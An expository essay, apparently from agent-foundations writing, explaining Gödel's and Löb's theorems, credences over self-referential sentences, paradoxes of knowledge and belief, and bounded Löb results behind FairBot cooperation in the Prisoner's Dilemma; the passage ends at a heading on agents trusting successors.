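# Self-reference and incompleteness in agents that reason about their own certainty

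## Background: proof, self-reference and degrees of belief

A reasoner that knows some arithmetic can reason about its own reasoning. Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what the reasoner can prove. Kurt Gödel used this in 1931 to prove his incompleteness theorems. Later results used the same idea to show a limit on self-trust, meaning a reasoner's belief that its own present or future beliefs are true or well calibrated. A consistent reasoner that knows enough arithmetic cannot be certain that everything it is certain of is true.

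Logicians found the limit in formal proof, where a reasoner either has a proof of a statement or has none. Researchers in formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) and agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents that reason and act) study whether reasoners can avoid the limit by using degrees of belief. Both lines of work use the same few tools, most of them from the 1930s.

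### Theories and what can go wrong with them

A theory is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose language has symbols for zero, the successor of a number (the number plus one), addition and multiplication. Schwarz (2025) sets out PA's axioms in seven lines in *Logic, Computability and Incompleteness*. Two of them are that different numbers have different successors and that zero is not the successor of any number. Four more give the rules for adding and multiplying, such as x + 0 = x. The last line is a template called induction: if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then every number has it. Each formula of the language yields its own induction axiom, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

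A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, complete if it proves either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ of its language, and sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. For example, the theory of arithmetic whose only axiom is "any two numbers are equal" is consistent, because the axiom is true in an imaginary world with exactly one object. It is also complete, because all such worlds agree on every sentence of arithmetic. But it is not sound, because its axiom is false of the actual numbers. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Schwarz's textbook for the same course, explains that consistency depends only on the symbols, whereas soundness depends on what they mean.

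From here on, "theory" means a theory strong enough for basic arithmetic whose axioms a computer can list. This definition excludes the silly example, which contradicts basic arithmetic.

We can think of a theory as a person who becomes certain of a sentence when the theory proves it. Raymond Smullyan did so in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, where the simplest kind of reasoner believes every tautology (a sentence true by its logical form alone) and believes Y whenever he believes both X and "if X then Y".

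### Sentences as numbers

To let arithmetic describe proofs, Gödel gave every string of symbols a number. In the version that Schwarz's textbook uses, the symbol 0 has code 1 and the equals sign has code 5, so the string "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Those codes then serve as exponents on the first three primes:

2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Factorising 2430 recovers the string. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so applying the same method to their codes gives the whole proof a number too, though a very large one. Other schemes work equally well, provided a computer can translate between strings and numbers in both directions.

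A proof can be checked mechanically by testing whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Arithmetic can express every mechanical check, so there is a formula Proof(n, m) that is true exactly when n codes a proof of the sentence with code m. Adding "there is a number n such that" to the front of this formula gives the provability predicate. The usual shorthand for "the theory proves φ" is □φ. This notation is slightly misleading, because □φ contains the numeral for φ's code rather than φ itself.

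Incompleteness arises because the theory can confirm that φ has a proof, when one exists, by checking it, but may be unable to prove that φ has none. There are infinitely many candidate proofs, and no finite search can rule them all out.

The provability predicate of a theory such as PA meets three derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces them to a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used in 1939, which Martin Löb later simplified:

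1. If the theory proves φ, then it proves □φ.
2. The theory proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. The theory proves □φ → □□φ.

Condition 1 holds because every proof has a code number, and the theory can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof. Condition 2 holds because a proof of "if φ then ψ", followed by a proof of φ and then ψ as a last line, is a proof of ψ. Proving condition 3 amounts to carrying out the argument for condition 1 inside the theory itself. For PA this takes "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering", which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* omits. A reasoner that satisfies conditions 1 and 3 notices its own certainties and is certain that it notices them.

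Provability is not the only property that satisfies the three conditions. The formula "x is the code of a sentence" also satisfies them, as shown in one of the textbook's exercises. None of the conditions allows φ to be inferred from □φ. Sentences of the form □φ → φ make up the soundness schema, and Löb's theorem states that a theory proves such a sentence only if it proves φ.

### Sentences about themselves

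An English sentence can refer to itself without the word "this". The method is to put a phrase after its own quotation. For example, "is made of stone" gives a false but grammatical sentence: "is made of stone" is made of stone. A longer phrase gives a sentence that refers to itself: "gives an unprovable sentence when put after its own quotation" gives an unprovable sentence when put after its own quotation. This sentence is about the result of putting the quoted phrase after its own quotation, and that result is the sentence itself.

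The diagonal lemma does this in arithmetic, for any property that the theory can express. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* needs only one operation, the substitution of a numeral for the variable in a formula, which is mechanical and therefore expressible. Let A(x) express the property. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into formula number x has property A". This formula has a code of its own; call it k. Now put the numeral for k into B(x), and call the resulting sentence D. By construction, D is true exactly when the result of putting k into formula number k has property A. But formula number k is B(x), and putting k into it yields D. The theory can follow these steps, so it proves

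D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code. People like to gloss this as "D says of itself that it is A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* advises some caution here, because the lemma guarantees only that the two sides provably have the same truth value, which is less than having the same meaning.

Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth is that no consistent theory has a truth predicate for its own language, meaning a formula True(x) for which the theory proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of that language. Suppose a consistent theory had one. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence L, the liar, for which the theory proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). The truth predicate also gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so the theory proves L ↔ ¬L, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences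 of arithmetic.

The analogous move with provability gives no paradox, because the provability predicate really exists: the coding built it. The diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence G, loosely "I am unprovable", with

G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose the theory proves G. Then it also proves □G by condition 1 and ¬G by the equivalence, so it is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the claim that the theory has no proof of G.

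Showing that the theory does not prove ¬G requires more than consistency. Suppose the theory is consistent and proves ¬G. Then it proves □G, which states that some number codes a proof of G. But since the theory is consistent, no number does, and the theory can prove this for each number separately. Gödel called a theory ω-inconsistent if it proves that a number with some property exists and also proves, of each number, that it lacks the property. Such a theory can still be consistent, but it cannot be sound, so a sound theory proves neither G nor ¬G. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence there is a smaller-numbered proof of its negation", so that consistency suffices for both halves. In Smullyan's version, in *Forever Undecided*, a reasoner will never believe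 p and never believe not-p.

Although PA does not prove G, a stronger theory can. Anyone who trusts PA can add G as a new axiom, though the enlarged theory has its own Gödel sentence and is also incomplete. Since PA does not prove G, adding ¬G instead also gives a consistent theory. PA + ¬G contains all of ordinary arithmetic but proves the false sentence ¬G.

### Degrees of belief in sentences

What should a reasoner think about a sentence its theory leaves open? An obvious proposal is to hold it to some degree. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, with certainty at 1, and a credence function P assigns one to every sentence of the language. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call such a function coherent, relative to a theory, if it meets two demands:

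- if the theory proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that logically equivalent sentences get equal credence. If the theory proves φ ↔ ψ, then it proves that exactly one of φ and ¬ψ holds, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) = 1. Likewise, P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1, so P(φ) = P(ψ). Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes equal credence for equivalent sentences a separate axiom. Including it is safer with some other lists of axioms. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader's guide to a 2013 paper on probability and self-reference, gives three axioms: tautologies get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ). Commenters on the guide could not derive from these even that "p and q" and "q and p" get the same credence, and they concluded that the list also needs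 the axiom that equivalent sentences get equal credence.

Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that coherence has a second, equivalent description in terms of complete consistent extensions of the theory. Each extension settles every open question without contradiction (it is a "theory" only in a looser sense, since by Gödel's theorem no computer could list its axioms). If a total weight of 1 is spread over these extensions, the credence of φ is the weight of those that contain φ. Every coherent function arises in this way, and the *Walkthrough* describes how to recover the weighting from the function. The procedure goes through the sentences one by one. Whenever the choices so far leave a sentence open, a coin toss biased by its credence given those choices determines whether to add the sentence or its negation. In the limit, the process yields a complete consistent extension that contains φ with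 probability exactly P(φ).

Take PA and its undecided sentence G, and suppose a reasoner puts weight 0.9 on the extensions that contain G. Coherence then fixes a good deal else:

| Sentence | Credence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | 1 | PA proves it |
| G | 0.9 | the reasoner's choice |
| ¬G | 0.1 | exactly one of G and ¬G holds |
| ¬□G | 0.9 | PA proves it equivalent to G |
| "PA is consistent" | 0.9 | PA proves it equivalent to G |
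| "n codes a proof of G", for any given n | 0 | PA refutes it |

If this reasoner came to accept that PA is consistent, it would drop every extension containing the claim that PA is inconsistent, and its credence in G would rise to 1. The last row is odd but coherent. The reasoner gives credence 0.1 to □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G, but credence 0 to any particular number coding one. The 0.1 comes from extensions that describe a structure with additional "infinite" elements after all the ordinary numbers, one of which satisfies the formula for coding a proof of G.

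Coherence does not require the reasoner to be right about G, either. A function with P(G) = 0 is just as coherent as this one, but it assigns probability 1 to the false sentence ¬G. It is like the theory PA + ¬G, which is consistent but unsound. Garrabrant and colleagues accordingly treat coherence as the generalisation of consistency to probabilities.

Coherence is too strict in another respect. Most people would assign a credence of about 1/10 to the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π being 7, and Yuan uses this as an example of a sensible belief that coherence rules out. PA proves which digit it is, so a coherent function assigns credence 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine. No computable function is coherent. A coherent function is best understood as representing the beliefs of someone who has had infinite time to think.

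### The credence function and the credence symbol

P assigns numbers to sentences, but so far nothing in the language of PA refers to P. To have opinions about its own opinions, a reasoner needs a symbol for its credences in its language, written here as cr. P(φ) = 0.9 is a fact about the reasoner, while cr(⌜φ⌝) = 0.9 is a sentence in the reasoner's language, and P assigns a credence to it as it does to any other sentence.

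The definition of coherence does not require P and cr to agree. The *Walkthrough* gives the example of a function that has P(φ) = 1 but assigns credence 0 to the sentence cr(⌜φ⌝) = 1. Such a reasoner is certain of φ and certain that it is not certain of φ. It breaks no law of probability, because those laws treat cr as an ordinary symbol that could mean anything. Provability was different, because the coding used to define the predicate □ guaranteed that it satisfied condition 1.

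Any link between cr and P must therefore be added as a separate requirement, and the diagonal lemma can be used to construct sentences about cr, including credence liars, which state that their own credence is low. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász addressed the problem in the 2013 paper that the *Walkthrough* explains. In an excerpt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with the draft, they say that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

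### Three claims about certainty

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to pull apart three claims that a reasoner might make about itself, and that are easy to run together:

- Everything I am certain of is true.
- For each sentence φ, I am certain that "if I am certain of φ, then φ".
- I am certain of the single general statement "everything I am certain of is true".

A reasoner is sound if everything it is certain of is true. It can be sound without having any view about whether it is. Under the sentence-by-sentence claim, the reasoner is certain of infinitely many separate statements, one for each sentence φ. For a theory, these are the instances □φ → φ of the soundness schema; for a reasoner with credences, they are the instances of "if cr(⌜φ⌝) = 1, then φ". The general statement, that everything the reasoner is certain of is true, is a single sentence and contains the word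 "true".

A theory can be sound without proving every instance of the schema. PA is sound, but suppose it proved □G → G for its Gödel sentence G. It already proves ¬□G → G, which is half of the equivalence that defines G. Since either □G or ¬□G must hold, PA would then prove G, which it does not. Proving the whole schema does not make a theory sound either, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including every instance of the schema.

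The reasoner cannot formulate the general statement in its own language, because it would need a truth predicate for that language, and by Tarski's theorem a consistent theory has none. This is why logicians write soundness as a schema. In a richer language with a truth predicate for the old one, the reasoner could formulate the general statement, which would then imply each old instance of the schema. The instances may not be enough to prove the general statement, however, because a proof can use only finitely many of them. Similarly, PA proves of each number separately that it does not code a proof of G, but does not prove that no number does.

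## Why a consistent reasoner cannot prove its own proofs reliably

PA does not prove □G → G, the instance of the soundness schema for its own Gödel sentence. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. So if a theory cannot prove a sentence, whether G or any other, it also cannot prove that a proof of that sentence would be reliable.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked three years earlier. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability has a proof. The answer is not obvious, because H is true if it has a proof and false if it has none. But the theory proves H ↔ □H, so it also proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves H.

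### A proof that Santa Claus exists

Löb's proof follows the pattern of a paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, illustrates the paradox with Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then what S states holds, so if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed that S is true, Santa Claus exists. Deriving this from the supposition proves that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. That conditional is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

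The argument works with any sentence in place of "Santa Claus exists", so it proves everything. The usual diagnosis is that Tarski's theorem rules out S because it needs a truth predicate for its own language. But a theory does have a provability predicate, and "if S is provable, then Santa Claus exists" is a sentence of arithmetic.

The argument using "true" moved in both directions between S and "S is true". When "provable" replaces "true", Condition 1 still allows one of these moves, since once the theory has proved S it can prove □S. None of the derivability conditions allows the move from □S back to S. Löb's theorem assumes that move only for φ, the sentence at the end of the conditional, and this is enough for the argument to work.

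### The proof line by line

Suppose a theory proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the property "if x is provable, then φ", gives a sentence S for which the theory proves S ↔ (□S → φ). The theory then proves each of the following lines:

1. S → (□S → φ). This is half of the equivalence.
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), by condition 1 (what the theory proves, it proves to be provable).
3. □S → □(□S → φ), by condition 2 (provability carries over from an implication and its first part to its second).
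4. □S → (□□S → □φ), by condition 2 again.
5. □S → □□S, by condition 3.
6. □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
8. □S → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. S, because line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
10. □S, by condition 1.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ and show that a proof of S could be turned into a proof of φ. The argument uses the assumption only at line 7 and condition 3 only at line 5.

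If we think of the theory as a person, the theorem is about someone who is certain that if she ever becomes certain of φ, φ will be true. This is enough for her to reason her way to certainty about φ without examining φ itself, provided she knows arithmetic and satisfies the three conditions. If φ is false, she becomes certain of something false. Smullyan called a reasoner "modest" if he believes "if I believe φ, then φ" only when he believes φ. By Löb's theorem, every consistent reasoner who knows arithmetic and satisfies the three conditions is modest.

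### Gödel's second theorem

Let φ be a contradiction, say 0 = 1, which logicians write ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves ⊥, so no consistent theory proves its own consistency. This is the second incompleteness theorem, which Gödel stated in 1931. He outlined a different proof that used the sentence G.

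Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a theory T proves □φ → φ but not φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent. It contains both ¬φ and □φ → φ, so it proves ¬□φ, the statement that T has no proof of φ. This is equivalent to the consistency of T + ¬φ, so T + ¬φ proves its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. I find this the easier way to see why Löb's theorem holds, because trusting T about φ means ruling out that T proves φ when φ is false, and that requires a consistency proof that is not available.

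A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the result matters because it rules out David Hilbert's plan to prove the consistency of strong theories, such as ZFC, the set theory in which most of mathematics can be done, from a much weaker and safer starting point. If ZFC does not prove its own consistency, no weaker theory proves it either.

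Suppose a theory proves that it has no proof of some sentence. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so the theory can conclude that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. A consistent reasoner of this kind can therefore never be certain that it will never become certain of a given sentence. For example, it may well remain uncertain of G forever, but it cannot be certain that it will.

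A consistent theory can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. One example is PA + ¬G. PA proves that G is equivalent to PA's consistency, so PA + ¬G proves that PA is inconsistent. Since PA + ¬G contains PA, it also proves its own inconsistency.

### What is true and what the theory proves

The soundness schema is easy to confuse with related schemas. For each of four schemas, the table shows separately whether all the instances are true for a sound theory, such as PA, and whether the theory proves them all.

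| Schema | All instances true? | All instances provable? |
|---|---|---|
| φ → □φ | No; false for G | No |
| □φ → φ | Yes | No; only where the theory proves φ |
| □φ → □□φ | Yes | Yes; this is condition 3 |
| □□φ → □φ | Yes | No; only where the theory proves φ |

Condition 1 applies only to sentences the theory has already proved. It is sometimes confused with the schema φ → □φ, which would make every true sentence provable. The schema does hold when φ states that some number passes a mechanical test, because if φ is true, the theory can prove it by carrying out the test on such a number. The sentence □φ has this form, so □φ → □□φ holds.

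The instances of □φ → φ are all true because the theory is sound, and they express only that soundness. The theory proves an instance only when it already proves φ, in which case the implication follows trivially.

The last schema is the soundness schema with □φ in place of φ. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves an instance only if it proves □φ, and a sound theory proves □φ only if φ has a proof. So a reasoner of this kind can be certain that if it is certain of φ, then it is certain that it is certain of φ, but it cannot in general be certain of the converse.

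Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that no further law of provability softens these limits. Four things are enough to derive every general law about □ that a theory such as PA proves: the usual logic of "if" and "not", condition 2, the rule form of condition 1, and Löb's theorem written as an axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

### Knowledge and belief

So far, "certain" has meant "has a proof". Perhaps the problem is specific to proof, and a reasoner with a more reliable form of certainty would avoid it. Knowledge looks like a good candidate, because nobody can know a falsehood.

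David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960, in *A Paradox Regained*, that knowledge does worse. Write K(φ) for "the reasoner knows φ", where K, like □, is a predicate that applies to the codes of sentences. Their paradox of the knower works with a sentence D for which D ↔ ¬K(D), roughly "the reasoner does not know this" (theirs was a close variant):

1. Suppose the reasoner knows D. Whatever it knows is true, so D is true. But D is equivalent to the reasoner not knowing D. The supposition has refuted itself, so the reasoner does not know D.
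2. This is what D states, so D is true.
3. We have just derived D from some arithmetic and the principle that K(D) implies D. The reasoner knows both, and it knows what follows from them. So it knows D, which contradicts step 1.

Nothing in this argument mentions proofs, or supposes that a computer could list what the reasoner knows. An oracle would face the same contradiction.

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that an ideal believer that trusts itself believes everything, even if we don't assume that its beliefs are always right. An ideal believer believes all the consequences of its beliefs, and when it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Let B stand for belief, and let D now be equivalent to ¬B(D). The reasoner believes this equivalence because it is a theorem of arithmetic. Because it trusts itself, it also believes "if I believe D, then D". From these two beliefs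 it concludes that it does not believe D, and therefore that D is true. It now believes D, so it also believes that it believes D. This contradicts its earlier conclusion, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it believes everything.

| Assumption | Paradox of the knower | Thomason's paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What the reasoner knows is true | None; beliefs may be false |
| Self-trust | It knows that what it knows is true, case by case | It believes "if I believe φ, then φ", for each φ |
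| Closure | It knows what follows from what it knows | It believes what follows from its beliefs |
| Introspection | None | If it believes φ, it believes that it does |
| Arithmetic | It knows some | It believes some |
| Outcome | A contradiction | The reasoner believes every sentence |

Introspection is the assumption in Thomason's list that people most often want to drop, since human beings are not perfectly introspective. Without it, the reasoner's beliefs may be consistent, but it still believes D and still believes that it does not believe D, and both beliefs are false. So any reasoner that knows this much arithmetic, believes what follows from its beliefs, and trusts all of them is wrong about something.

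In 1963, Montague himself blamed the treatment of knowledge as a predicate of sentences. If K is instead a logical operator like "not", which attaches to a sentence without naming it, the diagonal lemma does not apply to K and D need not exist. Most modern logics of knowledge treat it as an operator. They are consistent because they leave out the sentences that lead to contradiction, which is a strange omission in a theory of reasoners who know about codes for sentences.

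### Trusting the old theory from a new one

We believe that PA is sound, so we can respond to Löb's theorem by adding every sentence □φ → φ to PA as an axiom, where □ means provability in PA. The new theory is sound if PA is, and it proves PA consistent. But it has more axioms than PA, so provability in the new theory is a different predicate. Löb's theorem applies to this predicate too, so the new theory does not prove its own soundness schema. We can add that schema as well, but the resulting theory has the same limitation, and so on.

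The diagonal lemma lets us define a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, which says "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves every φ, so it is inconsistent.

Gödel concluded from this in a 1951 lecture that nobody can set up a definite system of axioms, see that all of them are correct, and consistently claim that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency does not follow from the axioms. *The Unprovability of Consistency* works through the case of ZFC. Adding "ZFC is consistent" gives a new theory, adding the consistency of that theory gives another, and the union of the infinite sequence still cannot prove its own consistency. The extensions continue through the infinite ordinals (the numbers that count past infinity)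 up to a point where a computer can no longer list the axioms.

Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939, hoping to overcome incompleteness, and Solomon Feferman extended the work in 1962. Feferman proved that if each stage adds a strong enough form of the soundness schema, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage. But this result depends on how the stages are described. An infinite ordinal can be described by many different computer programs, and a suitably chosen description can encode the truth of the sentence to be proved. Choosing that description is then as hard as knowing that the sentence is true. The progression also doesn't help with self-trust, because each stage proves that earlier stages are sound but not that it is sound itself. An agent that wants to approve a successor as capable as itself has the same problem.

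### Giving something up

Another approach is to weaken the theory instead of strengthening it. Dan Willard has built systems that prove their own consistency immediately, because one of their axioms, constructed by self-reference, states that the system is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a contradiction, so Willard had to show that his systems avoid one. They do so by not proving that any two numbers have a product. A theory uses multiplication to reach large numbers quickly, and the codes of proofs about proofs are very large. A system that cannot show in general that these codes exist cannot carry out the argument for the second theorem.

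These systems fall short of basic arithmetic, so they do not contradict Gödel's theorem. They are interesting because they show how little arithmetic is needed for the theorem to apply. I don't think they are good models of a reasoner, since a reasoner that does not accept that every two numbers have a product can hardly follow ordinary reasoning about computer programs, including reasoning about itself. A theory that proves its own consistency can also leave most of its soundness schema unproved, so it may still be unable to prove that its proofs are reliable.

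The philosopher Graham Priest, in a review essay for Inference (2021), would rather give up consistency. He argues that the instances of □φ → φ are true by the very meaning of "prove", so an axiom system for arithmetic ought to capture them, and something in Löb's proof must be rejected. Some arithmetics prove the whole soundness schema and every true sentence of arithmetic, but they also prove both G and ¬G. They do not prove every sentence, because their logic does not allow one to infer everything from a contradiction. Modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B) also fails in this logic, so the last lines of Löb's proof do not go through. Priest points out that the standard results of number theory all survive. Still, a proof of a sentence in these systems does not rule out a proof of its negation, so they do not help someone who wanted self-trust in order to rely on proofs.

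Another proposal keeps classical logic and arithmetic but gives up introspection. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if their languages include self-referential sentences, as he thinks any logic for human-like reasoners must. The usual logic of belief has an axiom that the reasoner never believes a contradiction. The reasoner believes the axioms, so it believes in its own consistency. Because it also has the introspection that Löb's argument needs, it then believes a contradiction. The usual logic of knowledge has no explicit axiom of positive introspection ("if I know φ, I know that I know it"), but this follows from two axioms it does have, that whatever I know is true and that if I don't know something, I know that I don't.

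Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop both kinds of introspection. He keeps the axioms that knowledge implies truth and belief and that beliefs are consistent, and adds an axiom that an agent believes φ only if knowing φ is compatible with its beliefs. He rejects the stronger requirement that an agent believe it knows whatever it believes, because that would bring back positive introspection. Under these axioms, line 5 of Löb's proof is unavailable, and a small countermodel confirms that Löb's theorem does not follow.

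Dropping introspection protects Ahrenbach's logic from Löb's theorem, but not from the paradox of the knower. Its reasoner still knows every theorem, and whatever it knows is still true. These two principles make the logic inconsistent once it includes D ↔ ¬K(D), and Ahrenbach insists that sentences like D belong in the language. The logic's account of belief does not include self-trust. And a reasoner whose certainties are proofs cannot drop introspection, because condition 3 is a theorem about proofs rather than an assumption.

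### Limits on proof length

Real reasoners have finite time, so perhaps they need to trust only short proofs. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". For any particular φ and k, the theory can prove □ₖφ → φ by checking every string of up to k characters. If one of them is a proof of φ, the theory proves φ and therefore □ₖφ → φ. If none is, the check establishes that □ₖφ is false, so the implication holds trivially. The theory therefore proves every instance of its soundness schema for any fixed length limit, including the one for 0 = 1.

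This is only a partial escape, because checking all those strings takes a proof far longer than k characters. A reasoner limited to proofs of k characters cannot produce this certificate of its own reliability. A single short argument that covered every k at once would avoid this problem.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that Löb's theorem returns at exactly this point. Let p(k) be a statement with a parameter k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows fast enough, which under favourable assumptions means faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose the theory proves, in a single proof covering all k, that

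if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then there is some threshold above which the theory proves p(k) for every k.

The proof is Löb's with a length limit on each box. It replaces S with a sentence S(k), equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that checking a proof of length g(k) inside the theory fits within f(k). The argument up to line 9 gives a single proof, of some fixed length N, that S(k) holds for all large k. To prove S(k) for a particular k, we append a line containing the numeral for k. In binary this numeral has about log k digits, so the whole proof has about 2N + log k characters, which is less than g(k) for large k. S(k) therefore has a short enough proof, the theory can prove that it does, and p(k) follows.

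### Two programs that wait for each other

In one application, the theorem's conclusion is welcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they move. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. What does FairBot do when it plays against a copy of itself?

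The two copies cooperate, but people usually expect them to defect. They reason that for one copy to find a proof, it would have to prove that the other finds one, and so on without end, so both searches would run out. Critch reports that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got it wrong at first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% of whom still expected defection after five minutes of discussion.

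Both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and FairBot cooperates. This implication follows directly from the code, so the theory can prove it for all k in a single proof. The implication is also the assumption of the bounded theorem, so for large k the theory proves p(k), with a proof short enough for the programs to find.

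*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes an earlier version without length limits. Its FairBot could search through infinitely many proofs, so no real computer could run it. If the proofs are sound, neither version of FairBot ever cooperates with a program that defects against it. Because FairBot's choice depends on what the other program does, it can cooperate with a FairBot that someone else wrote in another language.

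Löb's theorem can lead to defection as well as cooperation. The mirror image of FairBot is a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It sounds more generous than FairBot, but if there is a short proof that two copies of it defect against each other, they defect. The same theorem therefore applies, and Critch and colleagues conclude that both copies defect.

FairBot also helps to show what is wrong with general self-trust. For FairBot, □ₖp(k) → p(k) is true because the program is built so that a proof that it will cooperate makes it cooperate. Most sentences are not like this. A proof that there are infinitely many primes of some kind does not make such primes exist, so a theory has no comparable reason to expect that its proof would be right.

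Critch's theorem assumes that the proof system can represent every computable function, write a number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations inside proofs. Critch and colleagues also assumed that the effort needed to check a proof inside the system grows only in proportion to the proof's length, which Critch had argued was reasonable to expect of practical theorem provers. Until recently, nobody had completed the argument for a fully specified system.

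Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have now done this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Their system is PA with two extra constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1. PA already represents the computable functions, binary numerals keep the written lengths of numbers short, and the new proof does not use abbreviations. They replace the assumption about checking with a weaker bound, which they prove. If a sentence has a proof of length ℓ, the system can prove that it does, and the length of this second proof is at most a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. This bound is much worse than a proportional one, but it is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is eventually far smaller than k. They checked the result and the cooperation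 of two FairBots in the proof assistant Lean.

Two FairBots may need a very large k before they cooperate. Even without constant factors, (log₂ k)¹⁶ exceeds k until k is above 10³². The bound is only what the proof needed, so the true threshold could be far lower, but nobody has computed it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of φ has to be than the proof of □φ → φ, and from this how large k must be before two FairBots cooperate.

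The machine-checked proofs also revealed a mistake. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and said it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against everyone. A proof that the program defects also proves the conditional, because it shows that "I cooperate" is false, and finding a proof of the conditional makes the program defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the program therefore defects whatever the opponent is like.

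Failed proof searches are harder to reason about than successful ones. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would gain more by defecting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* introduces PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would defect against such a program because its search for a proof of cooperation would fail. But proving that the search fails means proving that a statement is unprovable in PA, which PA itself cannot do. PrudentBot therefore makes the second check in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, which is one step up the progression of theories that Turing studied.

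When proofs are limited in length, PrudentBot can use a larger length limit but not a stronger theory. For each n, the system can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction of length up to n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of this proof must be at least some fixed positive power of n, but it is unknown whether a length of about n is enough. Duclaux and colleagues trace the undecided matches in their collection of programs to this question. In one of these matches, PrudentBot plays against itself. Both copies cooperate if the proofs that certify the failed searches fit within the limit, and both defect otherwise.

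## What the limit means for an agent that trusts a successor

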